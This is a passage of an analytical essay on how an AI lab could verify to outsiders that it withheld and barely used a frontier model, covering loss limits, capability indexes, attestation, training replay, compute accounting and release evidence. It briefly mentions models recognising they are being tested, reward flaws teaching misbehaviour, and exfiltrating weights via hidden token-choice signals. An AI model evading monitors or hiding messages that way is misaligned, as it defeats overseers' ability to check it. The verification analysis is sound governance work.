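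The losses aren't directly comparable because the labs used different test texts, and some texts are easier to predict than others. OpenAI used code from its own internal codebase, and code that follows strict conventions is easier to predict than a novel. Taken at face value, the losses would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, far ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparing percentage falls in loss doesn't solve the problem, because every text has some unpredictability that no model can remove, and nobody knows how much each lab's text contains.

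The models may also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with the negative logarithms adding up to 180 for each. If one splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 240, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. That difference is as large as OpenAI's whole improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI changed the way it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi passes on a concern that the published curve may not correct for this.

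Testers can compare models that use different tokens by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens. The labs would also have to run their models on the same text, which none of the models had seen in training. An outside body could choose a fresh text after the labs had committed to their weights. Customers can't run this test themselves, because labs sell their models after further training and keep the raw pretrained versions private.

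### Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss

Kaplan values loss as a research tool but thinks it would make a poor limit on its own. He first objects that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is 12 points stronger. Anthropic's unreleased models show the same problem, since the August model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score.

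He also argues that a lab could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. It could change how it reduces the learning rate near the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or leave the test text in a format the model isn't used to. The model could be just as strong after reinforcement learning, and customers wouldn't notice because they don't pay for low loss. But to lower an index score, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor has a better chance of catching a lie.

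If Lab A says it stopped at a loss of 0.80, a verifier who reruns the test may get exactly 0.80 and still not know whether Lab A made the figure look worse than it had to be. This is a serious weakness for restraint claims. The verifier would also need to examine how the lab trained the model.

Kaplan also objects that a limit would push labs towards smaller pretrained models and heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to misbehave. He compares four recent Claude models on an automated test of misbehaviour, where lower scores are better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being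 tested. He concedes that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor, but he expects the models monitoring them to improve too.

He would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of general ability after training, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants to track how much of model development AI does. Those measures would cover more of what matters, but they would bring back the elicitation problem that loss avoids.

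Loss at least tracks ability better than training compute does. California and New York both define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that, often much less. A lab can therefore truthfully report a small training run and still have one of the strongest models in the world.

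### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much room a limit on loss would leave for models to improve. Anyone can download open-weight models, so he could calculate the loss of each one himself. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and tested their pretrained versions on web text, code and other material that had appeared after their training data ended. He also corrected for differences in how they split text into tokens.

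Ivanov then fitted a formula that predicts a model's index score from its loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year over the period. The first rate is 52 per cent of the second, with an interval of 35 to 75. If the result carries over to the leading labs, a limit on loss would at best cut the speed of progress roughly in half.

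The 52 per cent estimate may well not carry over to the best closed models, which are stronger than any in the sample. A lab that could no longer improve its pretraining would presumably put more money and people into everything else, which would make the true figure higher. Restricting the sample to one lab's models also changed the estimate more than other checks did, though 52 per cent stayed within the error bars. But Ivanov got much the same answer with web text as with code, which weakens Ord's worry that OpenAI's curve mostly reflects a growing share of code in training.

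Lab A could exploit this gap without breaking its promise. If it froze its pretrained model on 1 March but went on with later training, the model would gain about 3.5 points in six months at Ivanov's rate, while its loss stayed the same. The lab would mislead people if it offered the unchanged loss as proof that the October model was no stronger than the March one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

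Ivanov's scores come from Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The index gives each AI model an ability C, and each benchmark, or standard test, a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Under the formula, a test stops being useful once models' abilities are far above its difficulty, because their expected scores are close to 100 per cent and a stronger model can hardly do better.

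Epoch AI has no access to Anthropic's three unreleased models, so their scores come from Anthropic. There are two reasons to take them seriously. For GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3, Anthropic's version of the index is within about two points of the scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Labs have also been fairly honest about public models. When Epoch AI reran a test of hard science questions on one model from each of eight developers, its results didn't differ significantly from the scores the developers had reported. But that check could only have caught exaggerations of more than about four to six points, and the developers knew that anyone could repeat the test. Nobody outside Anthropic can test the November model unless Anthropic gives them access.

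Claude Mythos Preview was easier to judge because Anthropic restricted access to it but did not hide it. Partner companies used the model, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In June 2026 Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a special version of its index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months) in exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

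One of the four tests behind much of the jump was Anthropic's own, so the evidence was not wholly independent. But the others included AISI's simulated networks. Mythos Preview completed one of these networks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

Epoch AI could also explain why some people had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that partners received in April. Others had relied on tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Lab A should therefore state which version of its model produced each result, and a commitment to the weights would let an inspector confirm this.

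Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much spending. The company AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

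Anthropic was broadly right about one of the two abilities it announced, and the evidence for the other was mixed. A verifier should ask for separate evidence of each ability that a lab cites as a reason for holding back a model.

### Turning a lead into months

Suppose that an outside tester puts Lab A's March model 7 points above the best public model. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the lead is worth

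7 / 14 × 12 = 6 months

The rate of progress is uncertain. Ivanov quotes an Epoch AI trend of 16.6 points a year, which would make the lead about five months. The rate also depends on the tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures but not on a fourth, a set of coding tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

The scores add more uncertainty than the rate does. Epoch AI, for instance, estimates GPT-5.2's score at 152, with an interval from 149 to 157. If each of the two scores could be wrong by 4 points, and the errors are independent, the lead could be wrong by √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. That would put the lead between 1.3 and 12.7 points, or about one to eleven months. The true range is probably narrower, because the scores of two models given the same tests are likely to share some errors.

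By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's November model was about six months ahead of Fable 5.2 and more than eight months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison with Astra favours Anthropic, which tested Claude in its best internal set-up but used the public version of OpenAI's model. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November, with a loss of 0.732, and Anthropic doesn't know its index score. A lab that is six months ahead of every released model may therefore not be ahead of its rivals' unreleased models.

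Lab A's lead over public models would not last either. If the best public score kept rising by 14 points a year, it would match the held-back model's score around 1 September. By the time Lab A released its model on 15 October, the model would be nearly two points behind the trend, and customers would have no reason to think it had ever been ahead.

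## Showing that the model was not used and that training stopped

Lab A says that between 1 March and 15 October it used the March model only for the tests and fixes it has declared. No single piece of evidence can prove this, so the lab has to list everything its chips did, prove that the list is true, and show that the chips had too little time left over to do anything else that matters.

### Attestation

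Attestation provides evidence for one entry on the list, by showing that a certain chip ran a certain model. It takes four steps:

1. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can check the chip's signature with the public key, but only the chip can produce it.
2. When the machine starts, it accepts only firmware (the lowest layer of software) that carries the manufacturer's signature. It then hashes each program it loads, and one of those programs hashes the model's weights. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
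3. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The machine returns a signed report containing that number and the measurements.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and looks for its own random number, which rules out an old report. It compares the software's hash with the hash of code it has reviewed, and the weights' hash with the one that Lab A committed to on 1 March.

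Much of this technology is already on sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes fused keys, signed firmware and attestation reports in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has used chips of this kind in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software. The pilot ran safety tests inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of the processor that can keep the model secret from the tester and the test questions secret from the lab.

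An attestation report can show that particular weights ran on a particular chip under particular software, but not that they ran nowhere else. Lab A could supply perfect reports from 99,000 chips and secretly run the model on the other 1,000. Baker and colleagues outline a stricter version, in which firmware that the lab cannot replace makes each chip log every job, so the lab can't delete a record or avoid making one. That would cover every chip with the feature, but Lab A could still own chips without it.

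Large models also run on many chips at once. According to Ansari in April 2026, the main limitation of Nvidia's system was still that it could seal off a single chip but not a job spread over several. Nvidia had said that wider support was coming. Current secure hardware also has known physical weaknesses, which matter here because Lab A keeps the chips in its own buildings.

### Following one model from training to release

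If Lab A fixes problems in its model during the delay, the October weights will have a different hash from the March weights, and the lab has to show that it made no changes other than the declared fixes.

The simple part is showing that customers get the model that was tested. Scher and Thiergart describe a TEE that hashes the weights, and the code that runs them, once during testing and again when customers use the model. If the hashes match, the model is the same.

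The verifier connects the model to its training by rerunning parts of that training. The lab saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, and keeps the data, settings and random numbers used between them. It commits to a hash of every checkpoint. The verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints at random. A computer that both sides trust loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, repeats the recorded steps and compares its result with the next checkpoint. Lab A would use the March weights as its first checkpoint and the October weights as its last. If the results match, the verifier learns what data changed the model and how much computing the changes took.

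Rounding makes the comparison harder than it sounds. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and AI chips don't always add in the same order. An honest rerun can therefore produce a different hash. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) deals with this by using two kinds of check when it reruns blocks of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The recorded inputs must match their hashes exactly. The recomputed output ŷ only has to be close to the recorded output y:

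‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ ≤ τ

where τ is a small tolerance. *OVIG* (2026) uses replay for a case in which one company trains a model on another's behalf. The company doing the training commits to its records, and an audit committee checks them against a limit published before the work began. It does not cover attacks on the optimizer state, the running figures that training uses to decide how far to move each weight.

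Any tolerance gives a dishonest lab a little room to alter the result. Removing the randomness would be better, and this now looks practical. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released software that makes its V4 model's calculations give identical results each time, supposedly with little loss of speed. A lab that trained this way could offer exact hashes for every segment.

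A lab could still fake the record. Baker and colleagues describe "glue-ing" attacks, in which a lab joins segments from different training runs and presents them as one. Each segment passes when the verifier reruns it, and a random sample is unlikely to include the join. The verifier therefore needs a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment, such as checking for sudden jumps in the weights. The verifier can also require the lab to start from random weights, so that it can't start with a secret model, and to use the data in a random order that the lab didn't choose, so that it can't arrange the data to reach a result it has already computed. Researchers have tested these defences only in small experiments. A random data order is also impossible in reinforcement learning where the model generates its own training data as it goes, and labs now do a lot of reinforcement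 learning.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the trusted computer. But according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), work on proving a whole training run is only beginning to produce prototypes. Proving which model answered a customer is closer to practical. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts full proofs at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. It proposes that the company instead commit to every intermediate value in a Merkle tree, then open a few of them along randomly chosen paths. This takes much less computation, but its guarantee is statistical.

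All of this shows how the October model came about. Lab A might also have trained a second model that it never mentioned.

### Checking entries at random

Lab A's chips may run millions of jobs in six months, and no verifier can rerun them all. But it doesn't need to. If a fraction f of the entries in the lab's records are false, and the verifier checks n of them at random, it finds at least one false entry with probability

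1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of entries are false, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, whether the log lists ten thousand jobs or ten million. Rarer false entries require more checks. If only 0.1 per cent are false, 300 checks have just a 26 per cent chance of catching one. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would raise this to 96 per cent.

The verifier should sample chip-hours rather than entries, so that a job that used a hundred times as much computing is a hundred times as likely to be checked. Suppose that Lab A hides 1 per cent of its computing in a single false entry among a million. If every entry is equally likely to be drawn, 300 checks have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it. Drawing 300 chip-hours instead brings the chance back to 95 per cent.

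The lab must also commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will check. If neither side trusts the other to choose at random, each can commit to a secret number. They then reveal both numbers and combine them to select the records, so neither side can control the selection alone.

Random checks find false entries, but they can't find a job that Lab A left out of the records.

### Adding up the chips' work

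*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing a small extra processor in a tamper-proof case with each AI chip or group of chips. This "guarantee processor" monitors the data going in and out and issues a signed receipt for each piece of work, listing the data used, the result and the number of operations. To find missing entries, the verifier adds up the operations on the receipts and compares the total with what the chips could have done.

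Other guarantee processors can combine these receipts without revealing the details. If three chips contributed X, Y and Z operations to a model, the combined receipt gives X + Y + Z, and a further receipt can show that the total was below some limit without revealing the total. Idle chips get receipts too, so the lab can prove that it ran no secret job by showing that the receipts for its declared work and idle time add up to the full capacity of its data centres.

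If each of Lab A's 100,000 chips can do 10^15 operations a second and the lab gets 40 per cent of that in practice, then in 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) it can do

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations

If the receipts cover 95 per cent of this, about 5.2 × 10^24 operations a month remain unexplained. The table shows how long Lab A would need to train some well-known models with those operations alone. OpenAI and Meta published the training compute for GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimated it for GPT-4, and the figure for DeepSeek-V3 follows from the model's published size and amount of training data.

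| Model or threshold | Training operations | Time needed with 5 per cent of Lab A's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 3.3 × 10^24 | 19 days |
| Threshold for stricter duties in the EU's AI Act | 10^25 | 58 days |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2.1 × 10^25 | 4 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 7 months |

Over the whole 183-day delay, the remainder comes to about 3.2 × 10^25 operations, 1.5 times what GPT-4 needed. Training methods have also improved since 2023, so the same amount of computing now produces a much stronger model. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used about a sixth as much computing as GPT-4. An unexplained 5 per cent could therefore hide a serious training run. To keep the remainder below the EU threshold for the whole delay, Lab A would have to account for 98.4 per cent of its capacity.

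Nobody has yet built guarantee processors to this standard. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect that achieving very high physical security could take several years. They also have not solved some problems, such as how to stop a lab from bringing in the results of secret computing disguised as training data. Ansari says the design still needs research, and cites an estimate that chip-makers would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in meters. It would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

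### How efficiently the chips worked

Without guarantee processors, the verifier has to estimate how much computation the chips did. This is difficult because, as Baker and colleagues report, AI chips can run at anything from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their theoretical speed, depending on the job and the software.

Suppose Lab A tells the verifier that its chips run at 40 per cent efficiency but has secretly reached 50 per cent. The declared work then takes only 80 per cent of the chip-hours. The other 20 per cent, running at the same 50 per cent efficiency, supplies about 2.6 × 10^25 operations a month. That is five times the remainder in the earlier calculation, and the lab's accounts would show no gap.

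If the verifier assumed that every declared job ran at the best known efficiency and treated any extra chip-hours as unexplained, an honest lab with slow software would look guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could use realistic figures for the best achievable efficiency, or help the lab reach them.

The verifier can also estimate how much computation the chips did from electricity meters, since a working chip uses more power than an idle one. The power needed for each operation varies with the type of calculation, the temperature and the chip's speed, so the verifier would have to calibrate the meters for each kind of job. Honest labs also repeat some operations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run declared at 10^25 operations for which the chips did 1.5 × 10^25. The verifier has to decide how much of the difference to accept as repeated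 operations.

Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chip will be imprecise, and recommend them mainly for cases where a small share of undeclared computing doesn't matter much. Such measurements are therefore much better suited to checking a promise not to start a huge training run than to checking Lab A's claim that it hardly used its model.

### Work that needs little computing

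Running a model takes much less computing than training one. A model with a trillion weights needs roughly 2 × 10^12 operations per token, two for each weight. Lab A's unexplained 5 per cent would be enough for about 2.6 trillion tokens a month. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem with about 130 billion output tokens, so Lab A could in theory do twenty times as much secret work every month. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of the efficiency, the unexplained 5 per cent would cover the Navier–Stokes work twice a month.

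Distillation needs even less computation. Suppose Lab A's March model generates 10 billion tokens, and the lab trains a smaller model with 100 billion weights on them. Generating the text takes about 2 × 10^22 operations. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or 6 × 10^21. The two steps together use 0.025 per cent of a month's capacity. All of Lab A's chips could do this in 11 minutes, or in under two hours at a tenth of the efficiency. To rule out a single job of this size, the lab would have to account for 99.996 per cent of what its chips could do over the 183 days.

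Ansari lists other ways to make a model more capable without a large training run, including fine-tuning, enlarging a trained model, and giving it more compute while it answers. Compute accounting would miss most of these.

Lab A would do better to control access to the March model than to count every operation its chips perform. Petrie and colleagues describe encrypting a model's weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them, and having those chips log every other chip they send the weights to. If the chips also run only software that records each request, the log will include every use of the model. The verifier can then examine perhaps a few million requests rather than 6 × 10^26 operations. An outside evaluator would still have to read some of the entries to decide, for example, whether a request was a safety test or research on the next model.

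Lab A has to set up the encryption before training finishes. If anyone copied the weights before Lab A encrypted them, the log would not record any use of that copy, even if it recorded every use of the encrypted one.

### Copies, rented chips and hidden chips

Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so checking the March weights in October can't show whether anyone made a copy. The verifier can only watch the routes by which a copy could leave the building. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device for this, to be installed on every data link between a data centre and the outside world.

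The device hashes all the data that passes through it and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Later, the verifier can pick any hash and demand the data behind it, which is then checked in a secure facility. Glass splitters in the optical cables give the lab its own copy of whatever the verifier receives, so the lab can confirm that the device sends only hashes. The device also rewrites parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side supplied.

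The lab could still hide information in the model's answers, because several words can be reasonable at the same point in an answer. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get through even the best checks on word choice. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Lab A, with half as many chips, would need less than five days. Exactly repeatable calculations like DeepSeek's could close most of this gap, since the verifier could rerun the model and should get the same words.

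The device exists only as a design, although its inventors expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. It would make it harder to send the results of secret work out of the data centre through the cables, but it wouldn't stop the work itself. Someone would also have to make sure that nobody carries the results out on a disk.

Lab A could also rent chips elsewhere. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now. If Lab A rents its chips, the cloud company can confirm the total independently. But each company sees only its own customers, and Lab A could rent from several or use an intermediary. A cloud company can also try to infer a customer's type of job from power and network use. Software has identified AI training correctly 95 per cent of the time across ten types of model,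 but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

Hidden chips are the hardest case, because every method so far starts from a list of chips that the lab supplies. Cankaya and colleagues exclude this problem from their design. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, since only a few factories make advanced chips. That would need a register covering every large buyer, which one lab can't set up. Lab A can show an auditor its purchase records and electricity bills, and its suppliers can confirm what they delivered. These checks would make it difficult to hide 10,000 chips, but probably not a few hundred.

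### Making a large training run impractical

A lab that has promised only to stop training could make large training runs impractical instead of recording everything. The simplest way is to switch off its chips, which an electricity meter can confirm, but then the lab can't serve its customers.

Scher and Thiergart favour a less drastic method that relies on the difference between training and serving a model. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights. Chips that serve customers mostly send out text. So the lab divides its chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Inspectors can check the cables in person and by camera without seeing any code.

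Lab A would have about 780 pods. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token is 4 bytes, a pod needs to send out about a megabyte a second. The gradients for a trillion weights, at 2 bytes each, take up about two terabytes. At a megabyte a second, a pod would need about 23 days to send them once, and a training run has to exchange them many thousands of times.

The method has limits. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, using techniques that exchange far less data. Reinforcement learning is also a problem because much of its computing goes into generating text, which the pods can still do. A single pod could also finish the distillation job described above in about six days.

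Power meters can give some further assurance. An inspector reads the lab's code once, confirms that the chips are serving customers, and records the pattern of power use. After that, the inspector only has to watch for changes in the pattern. Scher and Thiergart suggest the initial code check because power readings alone are easy to fake. For example, a lab could run its training 20 per cent more slowly so that its power use looks like that of another workload.

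For Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, pods and power meters would have been more useful than a full account of every job, because they would have given rivals evidence during the delay. But the company might also have had to stop other large training jobs, which it never promised to do.

### Six layers of checks

Because each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose using several at once. Their framework, published through the research organisation RAND, divides the task into four questions. Did the lab do the work it declared? Was that work allowed? Did its known chips do anything else? Does it have other chips? A lab that wants to cheat needs only one weak point, so the system is about as strong as its answer to the hardest question.

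They describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. The table lists these layers alongside the ratings that Scher and Thiergart gave the closest methods in November 2024.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Rating of the closest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of their own work | The verifier may not trust the chip's design or maker | Medium, 1–4 years (TEEs) |
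| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips and compare it with declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Medium, 2–5 years (guarantee processors) |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power, and a trusted computer reruns samples of the work | Estimates are imprecise | High, 1–3 years (sensors); medium, 1–5 years (rerunning) |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Few people may know, and they may be loyal | High, under a year |
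| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie successfully | High, under a year |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and satellites | Other countries can't easily check the findings | High, under a year (satellite images) |

Scher and Thiergart gave a medium rating to both compute accounting and a data centre that both sides trust. They estimated that compute accounting would take under a year and the data centre one to six years, including the time to put each into practice. "Medium" means that the method needs some invention, which a group of fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. "High" means that no major technical obstacle remains.

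These estimates, most of them made with low confidence, optimistically assume that governments would act as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. No such effort followed. In April 2026 Ansari still classed proof of training and on-chip meters as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. The replay systems published in 2026 have begun to fill that gap for fine-tuning, but not for the largest training runs.

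In another way the ratings are too strict for Lab A. In both surveys, they measure whether a method would work against a powerful state determined to cheat. A company has fewer resources than a state, and its staff can resign and talk. Ansari argues that even for a treaty, hardware only needs to reveal tampering, not prevent it. A method that couldn't settle a dispute between the United States and China might still give a regulator good reason to believe a lab.

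### What one lab could do now

Lab A could start with signed records of its own training jobs. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype in which engineers submit jobs to a platform that produces a signed list of the data, settings and resulting model. Outsiders can check the signature and compare any file with its recorded hash. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses existing open-source signing tools to tie similar records, including each run's start and end times, to a model's hash. A lab needs those times to support a claim that training stopped on a certain day. OpenAI could have kept such records when it slowed down Astra in August 2026.

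A signature proves who made a record, but not that the record is true. So Lab A should also save its checkpoints, data and random numbers, and use exactly repeatable calculations wherever practical. This lets someone rerun the work later, even if nobody has agreed yet who. The lab can put hashes of the records in a public register at the time, so that it can't change the records unnoticed in October.

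It can also take these steps without a treaty or new chips:

- Before training ends, restrict the model's weights to a small group of machines that log every request.
- Ask its cloud and electricity suppliers to confirm its chip-hours and power use directly to an auditor.
- Let the auditor draw 300 chip-hours at random each month and rerun the jobs on a few of the lab's own machines under supervision.
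- Publish the unexplained share of its computing each month, along with the efficiency it assumed.
- Split some of its chips into pods if it has promised not to start a large training run.

A regulator could get a good deal of assurance from this, but a rival would get less, because it has to trust the auditor and can't rule out hidden chips. The lab can't solve these problems alone, since guarantee processors, a data centre that both companies trust and a register of chips all need others' cooperation.

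The lab can also make it safe for staff to report a secret project to someone outside. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. With that many people involved, a large training run would be hard to hide, even without evidence from the hardware. Staff are much less likely to notice a distillation job that takes two hours. AI systems also do a growing share of the labs' research, so fewer people may need to know about a secret run in future.

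## Showing that the lab would otherwise have released it

Suppose Lab A has proved that it had a strong model on 1 March and barely used it before October. Its board says it met on 8 April and called off a launch planned for 15 April. A verifier can't observe a launch that didn't happen, so it has to use other evidence to work out whether the lab was really going to launch the model and whether something besides safety would have stopped it.

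### Records from before the decision

The most useful records date from before 8 April, when Lab A had less reason to shape them. They are stronger evidence if someone outside the lab holds a copy, and even stronger if a false record would have cost the lab money.

A launch calendar is weak evidence because anyone can easily write one. The verifier can judge it better by checking how closely the lab kept to earlier calendars. If Lab A's last ten launches came 40 days late on average, this model would probably have gone out around 25 May, and safety concerns would account for about 143 of the 183 days. The verifier can also look at what else the lab was doing. If Lab A launched a small speech model on time in April, a general shortage of staff or servers is a less likely reason for holding back the large one.

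Board minutes can show who raised the safety concern, what else the directors discussed and whether anyone mentioned cost. But directors know that outsiders may later read the minutes. Engineers' messages to each other from the same week are often more candid.

Customer contracts are better evidence. If a bank signed in February for access from 15 April, with a refund if Lab A was late, the bank can confirm both the contract and the refund. Revenue forecasts are also useful because lenders and investors often receive copies. If the March forecast includes $300 million a month from the new model, and the next forecast removes only that income, the difference is close to a direct record of what the lab expected to lose.

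Labs also have to reserve computing capacity long before they need it. In an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, the speaker explains that Anthropic buys based on demand forecasts because nobody can order a gigawatt of computing and get it the next week. The orders therefore predate almost any decision to hold a model back. But they rarely show much about whether the lab planned a release, because chips bought for a new model can serve an old one equally well. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* adds that contracted capacity may not yet have power or permits. Lab A should produce its plan for dividing up its chips on 15 April, and its cloud supplier should confirm that those chips were running.

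A lab could forge a calendar in an afternoon, but to fake all of these records it would have had to mislead customers, lenders and suppliers months ahead, while also paying some of them.

### Other reasons for a hold

Even a real launch plan can fail for ordinary reasons. The table lists the main reasons and the evidence that would help to distinguish each from restraint.

| Rival explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence for restraint instead |
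|---|---|---|
| The product was unfinished | Failed quality tests; engineers still building ordinary features | Every team except safety had approved the launch |
| The lab was short of chips | Waiting lists for existing models; chips freed by the hold went to customers | Serving chips stood ready, or went to safety tests |
| The model cost too much to serve | Forecasts of a loss on each request; work on a cheaper version | Customers had signed at a profitable price |
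| The lab feared legal trouble | A hold only in countries where the risk arose | A hold everywhere, including places with no such risk |
| The lab wanted publicity | A press plan that predates the safety tests; few lost sales | A hold that began before the public knew of the model; large lost sales |

Claude Mythos Preview faced the publicity objection from the start. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, said Anthropic's caution might be justified but also had "elements of a publicity stunt". Anthropic responded mainly with a list of software flaws the model had found. Amodei has also said that withholding the model hurt the company commercially.

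Publicity alone doesn't fully explain a hold. It gives a lab a reason to announce one, but not to give up sales, unless the lab had little to sell. So the sceptic also needs another explanation, such as high serving costs. In the Mythos case, there is also some evidence against a purely staged campaign. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), the model first became known through a data leak in March, before Anthropic announced anything, though the company could still have used the leak for publicity.

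The cost explanation is plausible. The Decoder reported that partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that the high price may reflect the cost of serving such a large model on the hardware available, and that better-suited chips would not be plentiful until late 2026. If so, Anthropic might have struggled to serve everyone in April, regardless of any concerns about hacking.

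One test is when the hold ended. A chip shortage should end a hold when chips arrive, and weak safeguards should end it when they pass their tests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, in June, well before the end of the year. This counts against the hardware explanation, though not decisively, since the company may have found capacity sooner than the post expected. Dianne Na Penn of Anthropic told Fortune that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". But the launch also came little more than a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares, and a company about to go public has an obvious interest in releasing its best product. Dated results from the guardrail tests would help to decide between these two explanations. Penn's account would fit well if the guardrails passed in late May, but not if they passed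 in April and nothing happened until the filing.

In September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff the company might coordinate a slowdown with rivals. OpenAI had already paused some internal training runs. At about the same time, it stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power. A lab that needs its chips for paying customers might well pause training for that reason and call it a safety measure.

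OpenAI did not present the two pauses that way. A staff member openly attributed the sign-up pause to capacity, and on 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already given security and alignment as the reasons for the training pauses. Astra was still unreleased then, so its popularity with customers can't have caused the training pauses, but OpenAI could have been short of chips for another reason. Its records of how it used the idle training chips in August would settle most of the matter. The stated reason holds up if OpenAI used them for the safety and alignment work it said it was putting first, and looks much weaker if it used them to serve ChatGPT.

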